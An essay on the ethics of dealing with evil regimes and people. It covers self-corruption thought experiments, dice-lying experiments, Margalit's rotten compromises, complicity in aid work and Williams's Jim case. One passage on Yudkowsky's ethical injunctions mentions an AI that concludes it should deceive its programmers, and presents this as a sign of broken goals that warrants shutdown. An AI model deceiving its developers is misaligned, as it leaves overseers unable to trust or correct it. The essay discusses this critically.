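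### The devil's three offers

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner turned Alexander's thought experiment into a short story, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The devil offers Gandhi $1 trillion for 20 per cent of his goodness, and adds that he will take Gandhi's soul unless Gandhi answers according to his honest moral judgement. Gandhi suspects a trap, but he accepts because the money could do immense good and he is near the end of his life.

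The next offer is far worse. Gandhi would get $100 million for another 20 per cent of his goodness, and five randomly chosen people would become mass murderers. He guesses that each would kill about ten people, compares the 50 deaths with the lives the money could save, and is appalled to find that he thinks it's a good deal. He isn't sure he would have thought so before the first deal. He asks a student to remind him to refuse the next offer if it is worse, and then accepts this one.

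The third offer is $10 million and a yacht in exchange for ten more murderers. Gandhi wants to take it, but the student shakes their head and he refuses. The devil protests that Gandhi has to follow his own moral judgement. Gandhi answers that he is doing so, because he believes in leaving room for self-doubt and trusting his students' advice.

Alexander's Gandhi chooses his limit before he takes any pills. This Gandhi accepts the first deal without a limit and has to set one later, with the goodness he has left. He admits that he might not have thought of a limit if the devil had taken more of his goodness. But he also relies on someone whose values the devil hasn't changed, which is safer than swearing an oath to himself. Afterwards he leaves the money with his students because he no longer trusts himself to spend it.

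Gandhi's refusal of the third offer is harder to judge than the story suggests. If $5,000 saves a life, $10 million would save 2,000 people, while the ten murderers would kill about 100. A wholly good person who counted only lives would accept, so wanting to accept doesn't prove that Gandhi has become corrupt. Refusing makes sense if he can no longer trust himself to weigh the lives correctly or spend the money well. It also makes sense if turning strangers into murderers is wrong no matter how many lives the money saves, which is an objection about complicity.

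### When virtue is the price

Both Gandhis hope to keep most of their goodness, but in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis considers a deal in which a person loses all of it. The deal is a puzzle for Christians who believe that the salvation of souls matters infinitely more than anything else. The Devil offers to ensure that seven people are saved, none of whom had a very good chance otherwise, in exchange for one person's soul. Accepting seems to be the noblest sacrifice anyone could make. But whoever accepts will come to hate God and be as despicable as anyone else in hell, and so seems to be both a hero and a damned soul.

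Lewis considers several verdicts on the person. Perhaps the person is no hero, because a ban on trading with the Devil takes precedence over even the best ends, or because people are meant to look after their own salvation. Perhaps the person isn't damned, because damnation depends on how someone's character came about. Lewis calls this small comfort, since the person would still have exactly the character of the damned. Or perhaps the person is first heroic and then damned.

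Lewis thinks a Christian should reject all of these verdicts and call the case "completely bogus". On the Christian view, God offers salvation to everyone, and each person freely accepts or declines it. The Devil can only tempt people to damn themselves, so he has no souls to sell. The philosopher Robert Adams pointed out to Lewis that the Devil could still make the offer fraudulently. Anyone who accepted it would be gullible and, worse, would lack faith, because they suspected God of allowing such a trade.

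This answer depends on Christian doctrine, so it doesn't help with a secular case where a person must become cruel to save seven lives. Lewis was content to say that such a person is good at first and evil afterwards. But he thought the idea of deliberately corrupting oneself was artificial. He thought people were more likely to deliberately slack off in improving themselves, with good and evil mixed together all along. That sounds much more like the husband, who never decides to become dishonest but gradually stops minding.

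Kavka took deliberate self-corruption more seriously. His third paradox is that it can be right for a rational and good person to try to make himself morally worse. This follows from his other paradoxes, on which a good defender ought to intend a terrible retaliation but can't. If he has no vengeful officer or automatic machine to retaliate for him, he may have to turn himself into someone who would. He can't do this just by deciding to, so he has to put himself under some influence that will change him, much as a lazy but ambitious student enrols at a good college hoping that the other students' habits will rub off. Kavka credits Donald Regan with a simpler argument for the same conclusion, based on a case of blackmail in which a villain will kill a great many hostages unless a certain good man corrupts himself.

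Thomas Nagel argued that nobody can justifiably sacrifice his moral integrity, because a person who does what is justified keeps his integrity. Kavka replied that people can lose their virtue without doing anything wrong at the time, by starting a process they expect to make them worse. His example is a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent street gang. The youth risks becoming a person who kills on purpose, whereas a driver who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger risks killing someone by accident.

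Under what Kavka called the Virtue Preservation Principle, it is wrong to deliberately make oneself less virtuous. He mentioned a possible exception for a social worker who joins a gang to reform it and expects to absorb some of its values, because the loss of virtue is a side effect and not the means to the end. For most people who deal with harmful partners, any corruption is also a side effect of pursuing something else. So even someone who accepts the principle might allow such deals when enough good would come of them.

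Kavka compared three people who face a catastrophe that only self-corruption could prevent. One refuses, and we suspect him of caring too much about his own purity. Another corrupts himself, and we admire the sacrifice but wonder how good he was to begin with if he managed it. The third tries his best to corrupt himself and fails, and Kavka thought people would admire him most.

If Kavka is right, a large enough benefit can outweigh damage to one's character. But the person who wants the deal is usually the one who estimates the damage and the benefit.

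### Rules that hold even when breaking them seems right

Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that people misjudge how much good their actions will do, and that their errors predictably favor themselves. Revolutionaries often begin by sincerely believing that they would rule better than the corrupt people in power, and power then corrupts them too. In his view they needn't have planned this. Their ancestors left more descendants by acting the same way, so people evolved to find good public reasons for acts that benefit themselves. He describes humans as running on "corrupted hardware". If seizing power seems righteous to someone, this may be only weak evidence that it would do any good.

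A person's certainty that he should seize power could be weak evidence that he should. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people have a chance to seize power and that doing so would benefit everyone in ten cases. Nine of the ten people with a good case recognise it, but a fifth of the other 990, or 198 people, wrongly believe that they have one. Only nine of the 207 people who feel sure are then right, or one in 23.

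Yudkowsky concludes that people should follow a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the group, even when it would benefit the group. He avoids writing "even when it seems to benefit the group" because people would reply that their cheating really would. He still judges the rule by its consequences. Minds that overestimated the harm they did to others, the opposite of the human bias, would need a rule telling them to be more selfish.

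*Ethical Injunctions*, from the same year, applies the idea more widely. An ethical injunction is a rule against doing something even when it is the right thing to do, which in practice means even when one has concluded that it is right. One reason to have such rules is self-serving bias. Another is that some kinds of act usually go well but occasionally end in a disaster that nobody had thought of. Suppose a type of deal gains 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 2,000 in the other. It loses about 10 on average, but someone who makes twenty such deals has an 82 per cent chance of seeing only gains.

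Yudkowsky argues that people who know about these dangers can't reliably correct for them by including them in the calculation of whether to rob a bank, because they would do the new calculation with the same unreliable brain. He also observes that people who think they have outgrown their ethics nearly always argue for less strictness, although a more complicated world might call for more. He accepts that people can sometimes outgrow a rule they were taught, but says they should work out whether they have before they are tempted to break it. Gandhi should choose his limit before taking the first pill for the same reason.

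His original example was an AI whose programmers have not finished giving it its goals. If it concludes that it should deceive them, something has probably gone wrong with those goals, so the programmers would want it to shut down without reconsidering.

Firm rules also prevent some good deals and some necessary acts. Yudkowsky proposes that nobody should ever murder an innocent person who has helped them, then describes a hard case for that rule. During the Second World War, saboteurs boarded a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. A watchman found them, believed their story that they were escaping the Gestapo, and let them stay. One of them, Knut Haukelid, considered warning him but decided that a warning might endanger the mission. The saboteurs sank the ferry, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway,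 yet he says he can't condemn the decision. He also doubts that he could endorse injunctions with no exceptions.

The reply to this objection is that a rule can be worth having even if following it is sometimes a mistake. In the example with 1,000 people, a ban that everyone obeyed would prevent 198 harmful seizures of power and nine beneficial ones. It would be worthwhile unless a beneficial seizure did more than 22 times as much good as a harmful one did damage. A ban on ordinary trade, by contrast, would mostly prevent useful exchanges, because most deals that look good to both sides are good. So this reasoning supports firm rules against a few kinds of act, such as fraud or killing, where people gain personally and often misjudge. It would support a rule against ever dealing with bad people only if there were evidence that people judge such deals just as badly.

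Even those who want firm rules disagree about which ones to have. In *What Deontological Bars?*, Alexander tries several ways of choosing them. A rule against anything that would be bad if everyone did it would allow Ukraine to disband its army, since a world without armies would be better. But disarming alone would be disastrous. A rule against being the first to break a working norm would let him spread misinformation on his blog, because other people already do. His best attempt forbids whatever would be bad if everyone did it, except where others have already abandoned the norm and keeping to it would mean losing to them.

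He notices that a rule which lets people ignore broken norms might also let someone become a concentration camp guard, provided the guard was only 90 per cent as brutal as his average colleague. The corruption argument gives such a person a separate reason to turn the job down. He would work every day among people crueller than himself, and because he promises only to be less brutal than they are, he could get worse if they did and still keep his promise.

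### Experiments on lying together

Experiments can partly test whether bad company changes people. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) put German students in pairs. The first player rolled a die in private and typed in a number. The second player saw that number, then did the same. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, so two sixes earned them €6 each. Otherwise, neither earned anything. They played 20 rounds, one of which counted for payment, and nobody could check their rolls.

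Honest players would match about one time in six. Weisel and Shalvi also tested people who rolled both dice alone, and pairs in which the second player had less to gain from a match:

| Who rolled, and what a match paid | Average matches in 20 rounds | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Honest play | 3.3 | 17% |
| A pair who both earned the number reported | 16.3 | 82% |
| A pair in which the second player earned €1 for any match | 12.2 | 61% |
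| One person rolling both dice | 11.0 | 55% |
| A pair in which the second player earned €1 whatever happened | 8.3 | 42% |

People therefore lied considerably more with a partner who shared the profits than alone. They also lied somewhat when only the partner gained. When both earned the number reported, half of the second players reported a match in every round, which would almost never happen by chance.

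The partner's behaviour also seemed to matter. In five of the 20 pairs who shared the profits equally, the first player reported a six every time, and all five second players matched every time. In the other 15 pairs, only five second players matched every time. These numbers are small, but Weisel and Shalvi found a similar pattern with British students. Five of the seven second players whose partner always reported a six matched every time, compared with seven of the other 33. Doubling the stakes made no difference to the lying.

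Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in *The collaborative roots of corruption?* and stressed that context matters. FORRT's replication database, on its page *The collaborative roots of corruption*, classes their result as mixed, but based only on the abstract.

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 experimental treatments, in which 10,923 people made 87,771 decisions, and its results support those of the original study. People lied more when their partners lied, and they lied more as a task went on. They lied less when a third party would suffer for it, and less in field studies than in the laboratory. Nobody would have punished the groups for lying, but on average they took only 35.6 per cent of the extra money they could have made by it, according to a Scientific American article about the results.

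Some people take part in a fraud just by ignoring it. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of Volkswagen, whose top managers ignored a fraudulent method of making emissions seem lower. The husband could begin the same way, by never asking what the acquaintance does with his favours.

### Whether dishonesty grows

The argument from corruption also depends on small wrongs leading to larger ones. Psychologists call this the moral slippery slope effect, which *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* (2025) describes as a tendency to repeat and escalate unethical behaviour once it has begun. In a well-known study, Garrett and colleagues found that people told bigger self-serving lies over time. They attributed this to people getting used to the bad feeling that lying causes.

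*Cognitive load promotes honesty* reports an experiment in which dishonesty seemed, if anything, to decline over time. It suggests that the method of payment may explain the difference from Garrett's result. Garrett's participants were paid for one randomly chosen round, while participants in this experiment were paid for every successful round and may have grown used to the reward. If the method of payment can reverse the trend, dishonesty does not always escalate.

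Some people may also be easier to corrupt than others. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* found that people who made moral excuses for an unethical act were then more inclined to behave unethically again, especially if being moral mattered little to their self-image. In its first two studies, though, participants only imagined the act. The result suggests that a partner who supplies excuses could do more damage than one who only pays, and that he would do the most damage to people who already cared least about morality.

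This evidence comes from a field with a poor record of replication. Bartoš, in *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research*, examined 286 statistical results from 99 articles. He estimated that few would replicate and that many studies with less striking results had never been published. Of 61 articles that reported several tests, 11 contained results that looked too good to be true. Other researchers have failed to reproduce several findings about dishonesty, so the exact figures in any single study deserve little weight.

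Even reliable results of this kind would provide little evidence about lasting changes in character. Weisel and Shalvi's sessions took less than an hour on average. Their students lied to researchers about dice rolls, with partners they had just met, and nobody measured whether they were less honest the following week. People who lie more in the last round than in the first may simply have noticed that nobody is verifying their reports. In that case they would have better information but the same values, whereas Gandhi's pills change what he wants.

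Evidence that dishonesty persists with new partners or in new tasks would be more relevant. To get it, researchers would have to assign people at random to honest or dishonest partners, wait several months, and see how they behaved with somebody new. They would also need to ask participants what they now thought of their earlier lies. Someone who regrets them has behaved badly under pressure, but someone who no longer sees anything wrong with them has undergone a change in values, like Gandhi at 95 per cent.

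## The moral case against agreements with evil regimes and people

A husband who gives false testimony in exchange for the acquaintance's silence helps send an innocent man to prison, however well the deal works out for him. Some philosophers think certain political agreements are wrong in a similar way, even if both sides keep them and they prevent a war.

### Rotten compromises

A rotten compromise establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, one that combines cruelty with humiliation. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, a talk about his book of the same name, Margalit (2009) used "humiliation" to mean treating human beings as if they were not human. The people who suffer under such a regime usually have no part in the agreement.

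Margalit, who helped found the Israeli movement Peace Now, thinks most political compromises are good, especially those that bring peace. In his view, a country may even give up land that rightfully belongs to it. He makes an exception for inhuman regimes. Morality, he argues, concerns how people should treat each other simply as human beings, so a regime that treats some people as less than human attacks the basis of morality, not just one of its rules. He therefore does not accept peace as a sufficient reason for agreeing to such a regime.

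Margalit (2006), in *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace*, illustrated the limit with two imaginary states. Over-Dog conquered two provinces, Bread and Butter, from Under-Dog more than a generation ago. Bread is full of Under-Dog's people, who live under harsh military rule. Butter is nearly empty, but it contains Under-Dog's most revered battlefield and probably some natural gas. Over-Dog offers to return either province if Under-Dog permanently gives up its claim to the other.

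Taking Bread would be a shabby bargain, since Butter belongs to Under-Dog too, but Margalit thinks Under-Dog may accept it and must then keep its word. Taking Butter would be rotten, because Under-Dog would be agreeing to leave its own people in Bread under a cruel regime when it could have freed them. If Over-Dog offers only Butter and demands that Under-Dog drop its claim to Bread, Under-Dog should refuse unless the deal also ends the cruelty in Bread.

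In the 2009 talk, Margalit said that people must avoid rotten compromises "come what may". In the earlier lectures he had called this an overstatement and allowed a rotten compromise if, and only if, it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. That exception could be very wide, because war also attacks our shared humanity, as Thomason notes in a review also called *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*. An agreement that abandons one province to a cruel government might prevent a war in which soldiers torture and starve the people of ten provinces, and a leader who wants to sign can usually claim that it will prevent one.

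### Munich and Yalta

At Munich on 29 September 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, a mostly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Hitler promised to make no more territorial demands in Europe, but less than six months later his army was in Prague. Many people condemn the agreement because Hitler broke it. Margalit considers trusting him "an empirical blunder, not a moral sin", and thinks the agreement was rotten for a different reason.

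Margalit concludes that the Munich agreement was rotten because Hitler signed it, not because of its motive or terms. Even Churchill, who opposed the agreement, acknowledged that Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain sincerely wanted peace. As for the terms, Margalit imagines that Walther Rathenau, a respected statesman of Germany's democratic Weimar Republic, had asked for the same land because three million Sudeten Germans had a right to self-determination. The argument might have been flawed, since Czechoslovakia would have lost its border defences, but it would have been a moral argument. Margalit calls Hitler's evil "radical", meaning that Hitler tried to destroy morality itself by denying that all people share a common humanity. On this view, Munich would have been just as rotten if Hitler had kept his promise.

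But replacing Hitler with Rathenau also changes the agreement's effects. The Jews and Social Democrats of the Sudetenland would have become citizens of a democracy instead of facing persecution under Hitler. Munich may therefore be rotten by Margalit's ordinary definition, because it brought more people under an inhuman regime. This explanation also handles harmless agreements better. Britain and Nazi Germany exchanged badly wounded prisoners during the war, and it would be strange to call that exchange rotten because of who ran Germany.

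A member of Margalit's audience suggested instead that Munich was wrong because it harmed Czechoslovakia without giving it a say. The four powers did not let the Czechoslovak representatives who came to Munich present their case. Margalit agreed that most rotten compromises harm a third party. But if this was the main thing wrong with Munich, a deal with Rathenau made without consulting the Czechs would have been wrong too.

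Churchill's alliance with Stalin in 1941 is a harder test of the idea that the signatory matters most, because Stalin's regime had by then killed far more people than Hitler's. In a 2010 review of Margalit's book for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Gray explains that Margalit defends the alliance because he thinks Stalin's evil was not radical. On his account, Soviet ideology was callous towards living people but still promised a classless society for all humanity.

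Gray also thinks the alliance was right, but he disputes the reason. Lenin had described the rich as vermin and ordered the shooting or deportation of hundreds of prostitutes, and Gray argues that this denied whole groups the protection of morality. If he is right, Churchill made a justified pact with one radical evil against a worse one, so a partner's evil isn't enough to make an agreement rotten.

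Margalit condemns the Yalta agreement of February 1945 for its terms, because Britain and the United States accepted Stalin's cruel and humiliating rule over eastern Europe. The Red Army had already occupied Poland, so refusing to sign would probably have freed nobody, but Margalit objects that the agreement gave this rule legitimacy. A defender could reply that the text promised free elections in Poland, so Roosevelt and Churchill did not formally endorse tyranny. The strength of that reply depends on how good their reasons were for believing Stalin, so trust can matter to whether an agreement is rotten.

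Yalta also led British and American forces to return more than two million people to the Soviet Union, by Gray's count. Most were Soviet soldiers whom the Germans had captured, and some had never been Soviet citizens. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, argued that returning them was necessary to keep good relations and get Allied prisoners back. Margalit found no evidence that the Soviets had threatened to hold those prisoners, who numbered about 25,000, or that a refusal would have ended the alliance. The case against this part of Yalta is much stronger, because the Western Allies were doing the harm themselves and could have stopped.

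### The founders' compromise over slavery

The US Constitution of 1787 prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and it required free states to return people who had escaped slavery. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison called it "a covenant with death and an agreement with hell". Margalit thinks it is fair to judge the founders by this standard because abolition was a realistic option in their society, unlike in ancient Mesopotamia.

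In his lectures he did not give a final verdict. The founders did not establish slavery, and he thought the union had probably done more to undermine it than to maintain it. But the moral judgment depends on what they could reasonably have expected. If they had good reason to think that the union would maintain slavery, the compromise was rotten. If they expected the union to end slavery sooner, the judgment also depends on how much sooner.

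Margalit's limit is a generation, which he calls the "desert generation" test, after the Israelites who died in the desert before their children reached the Promised Land. People may choose to sacrifice their own lives for their children's future, but nobody else may impose that sacrifice on them. James Madison, one of the Constitution's main authors, admitted that twenty more years of slave imports would do great harm. He defended the clause allowing them because the previous arrangement had set no time limit. Margalit rejects this defence unless there was no other way to prevent something much worse.

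By 2009 he had decided that the compromise was rotten. He distinguished clauses that slightly spoil an agreement, like a fly in the ointment, from clauses that ruin it, like a cockroach in the soup, and he put slavery in the second group. He thought the case for the union would have been very strong if the founders had agreed to abolish slavery by 1808. They did not, and the number of enslaved people grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860.

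The best defence of the founders is that, without the compromise, the southern states might have formed their own country and kept slavery even longer. But if the northern states had refused to sign, they could at least have sheltered people who fled to them. Returning those people to their owners contributed to slavery far more directly than sharing a Congress with slaveholders did. Judging the Constitution only as a whole misses this difference.

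### Degrees of complicity

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a way to compare such contributions. Their summary of the book, also titled *On complicity and compromise* (2017), defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that somebody else commits. People who carry out the wrong together are more than complicit. Someone whose involvement has no effect, such as a person who pardons a crime long afterwards, may be less than complicit.

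How much blame a contributor deserves depends on four things: how bad the wrong is (*B*), how responsible the contributor is for helping (*R*), how much the help matters (*C*), and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose (*S*). *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the formula as

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*).

People are responsible for contributing to a wrong only if they act voluntarily and know, or should know, both that they are contributing and that what they are contributing to is wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery, but his responsibility, *R*, is zero, so he deserves no blame. The size of the contribution depends on whether the wrong could have happened without it, how close it was to the wrong, and whether the contributor could reverse it.

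Suppose a militia besieging a town demands $50,000 a month from an aid agency to let food in, and the militia's abuses have a badness of 100. The agency knows what it is doing, so *R* is 1, and it does not want the militia to win, so *S* is 0. If the militia already makes $5 million a month from smuggling, the payment's contribution might be 0.01, which gives a blame score of 1. If the militia could not keep up the siege without the money, the contribution might be 0.5 and the score 50. If the agency had no way of knowing where its money went, the score would be 0.

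Nobody can measure these quantities so exactly, but the formula shows what the agency should find out before paying. Even a high score means only that paying needs to be justified, and the agency must still weigh it against the number of people who would starve without the food.

Lepora and Goodin apply their account to the camps that sheltered refugees from Rwanda between 1994 and 1996. Soldiers and militias who had just committed genocide took control of the camps, diverted aid, trained recruits and used the refugees as human shields. Aid agencies knew that their supplies strengthened these men. Lepora and Goodin think this made the agencies complicit in the abuse of the refugees, though not in the genocide itself.

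The most serious act of complicity was setting up the camps without separating the armed men from the civilians, because the later abuses depended on it. Supplying food and water during the cholera epidemic mattered less to the militias and saved many lives. Lepora and Goodin conclude that emergency help at the height of the epidemic was right despite the complicity, but that agencies should refuse to help when their contribution to the wrong outweighs the good they do.

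Lepora and Goodin therefore accept that complicity can be "the best thing to do in a bad situation", a phrase Hugo Slim quotes in his review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* (2013). One of their examples is Oskar Schindler, who consorted with Nazis and helped the German war effort while saving Jews from the Holocaust. Margalit could approve of Schindler too, because Schindler's dealings prevented much worse cruelty. But Margalit could not approve of someone who helped maintain an inhuman regime for prosperity or a quiet border, however large the benefit, whereas Lepora and Goodin would at least weigh that benefit.

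### Jim and the captives

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in which the person making the deal must commit the wrong himself. Jim, a botanist, arrives in a South American town where a captain is about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim, as an honoured guest, shoots the other one. If Jim declines, the soldiers will kill all twenty. The captives beg him to accept. Philosophy Talk's *Bargaining with the devil*, which retells the story with fifteen captives, observes that a utilitarian would shoot and a follower of Kant presumably would not.

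Williams thought Jim should probably shoot. But he objected to the utilitarian's reasoning, which makes the answer obvious and gives no special weight to Jim being the killer. For Williams, people have integrity when they act on the commitments they take most seriously. If they must abandon those commitments whenever somebody else's plans change which action produces the most utility, it is hard to see how their lives are their own.

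Wanting to keep one's hands clean is a different motive from integrity. Williams later called it "moral self-indulgence" to care about one's own virtue at the expense of the people one's actions affect. If Jim would be relieved to see a companion shoot the captive for him, he is probably more worried about his own record than about the captive. Someone with integrity might also refuse, but because he could not bring himself to shoot a helpless man.

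The captives' wishes matter as well. If Jim chooses at random, accepting the offer reduces each captive's chance of being killed from certainty to one in twenty, and all of them want him to accept. The Czechs, by contrast, did not ask for the Munich agreement, and the innocent man gains nothing from the husband's false testimony. One can therefore condemn both deals and still think Jim should shoot. Unlike the person in Lewis's bargain with the Devil, Jim also doesn't have to become evil, since he can shoot and remain horrified by it.

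Williams made the captain's offer reliable and unrepeated, which removes most of the other reasons for refusing it. A real captain who learned that visitors would kill for him might set up the same situation for the next visitor.

### The case for negotiating

In *Bargaining with the Devil* (2010), Harvard law professor Robert Mnookin presumes that people should be willing to negotiate even with an enemy they consider evil, unless they can show that it would be a mistake. He asks what each side wants, what each could do without a deal, whether any agreement would be better for both, what drawbacks negotiating would have, and whether the other side would carry out the agreement. The drawbacks include a damaged reputation and a bad precedent, so he treats the incentive argument as one consideration among several.

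The presumption in favour of negotiating can be overridden. Mnookin thinks Churchill was right to reject peace talks in May 1940, when some of his colleagues wanted to explore terms through Mussolini. Hitler was unlikely to honour an agreement, and merely starting talks could have destroyed British morale. But Mnookin thinks Nelson Mandela was right to begin talking to South Africa's apartheid government while in prison. Margalit could agree about Mandela, who was negotiating with a cruel and humiliating regime to end it.

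Mnookin warns that calling someone evil can distort judgement. People who see their opponent as a devil may stop asking what he wants and overestimate their chances in a fight. Margalit is aware of this danger. In 1956 Eden, by then prime minister, saw Egypt's President Nasser as another Mussolini after Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal. When Margalit discussed the affair with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Berlin told him about a man who attacked a boiling kettle because he hated steam locomotives and thought one had to kill them young. A rule against agreements with radical evil is particularly easy to misuse in this way.

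Weighing the consequences of a deal can also lead to mistakes. A careful calculation based on Chamberlain's beliefs about Hitler would have favoured signing at Munich. Mnookin's method is only as good as the estimates people put into it, and someone desperate for peace will tend to overestimate the chance that the other side will keep the agreement.

He expects more pragmatism from leaders than from people who decide only for themselves. The Soviet dissident Natan Sharansky refused to bargain with the KGB and spent years in prison as a result, but when a leader refuses a deal, other people usually suffer the consequences. These may be hostages, who die more often when their governments won't make concessions, or civilians in a war that a rotten peace would have ended. Margalit's own objection to sacrificing a desert generation applies here, because these people did not choose the sacrifice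 either.

Supporters of refusal can answer that a kidnapper is responsible for killing a hostage, while a government that signs away a province helps oppress the people who live there. That difference is important, but it is a weak reason to refuse a deal when the people it would harm want it, as Jim's captives do. If the deal moves the harm from one group to another, as at Munich, the consent of the group that would benefit does not settle whether the deal is right.

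### Talking, trading, conceding and granting legitimacy

"Dealing with" an evil regime can mean talking to it, trading with it, conceding to it or granting it legitimacy. Talking is exchanging messages, perhaps only to learn where a captive is. Trading is giving the regime something it wants in return for something else. Conceding includes giving the regime what it asks for in a trade, as well as paying a ransom. Granting legitimacy is treating the regime as entitled to its power or to what it has taken.

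| | Talking | Trading | Conceding | Granting legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margalit | Allowed | Forbidden if it helps to maintain an inhuman regime | Forbidden on the same condition, but with no fixed rule under coercion | Forbidden if it endorses inhuman rule |
| Lepora and Goodin | Allowed unless it contributes to a wrong that outweighs its benefits | Depends on the contribution and the benefits | Depends on the contribution and the benefits | Can itself be a contribution to the wrong |
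| Mnookin | Presumed to be right | Depends on costs, alternatives and likely performance | Depends on the same things | A cost to consider |

Margalit's prohibitions also have the exception for preventing much worse cruelty. Williams doesn't forbid any of the four outright, and in Jim's case he probably accepts an act far more terrible than any of them.

Margalit's definition covers agreements, not conversations, so it does not by itself rule out negotiating with North Korea or the Taliban. Philosophy Talk suggests that his view would, and asks whether anyone can prohibit such negotiations when inhumane regimes are a fact of life. Margalit once went to Gaza to talk to leaders of Hamas, though he later called the trip crazy because he had been entirely in their hands. He acknowledges that talking can grant legitimacy. A government that has called a group terrorist may find it harder to accept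 the group as a negotiating partner than to make any concession in the talks.

When asked about inhuman regimes with nuclear weapons, Margalit said that a deal might be acceptable if the weapons amounted to coercion, but not otherwise. This almost reverses the incentive argument, which is strongest against giving in to threats and gives little reason to refuse an honest offer. A government that followed both arguments would refuse both to pay a cruel regime's blackmail and to accept its generous offer to share the profits of a slave-labour mine.

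An agency or government that has to make a concession can sometimes do so without granting legitimacy. In the Rwandan camps, the UN refugee agency let militia leaders draw up the lists of food recipients. This made it easy for them to steal supplies and gave them official authority over the refugees. An agency that pays a militia to let its trucks through can still try to draw up the lists itself.
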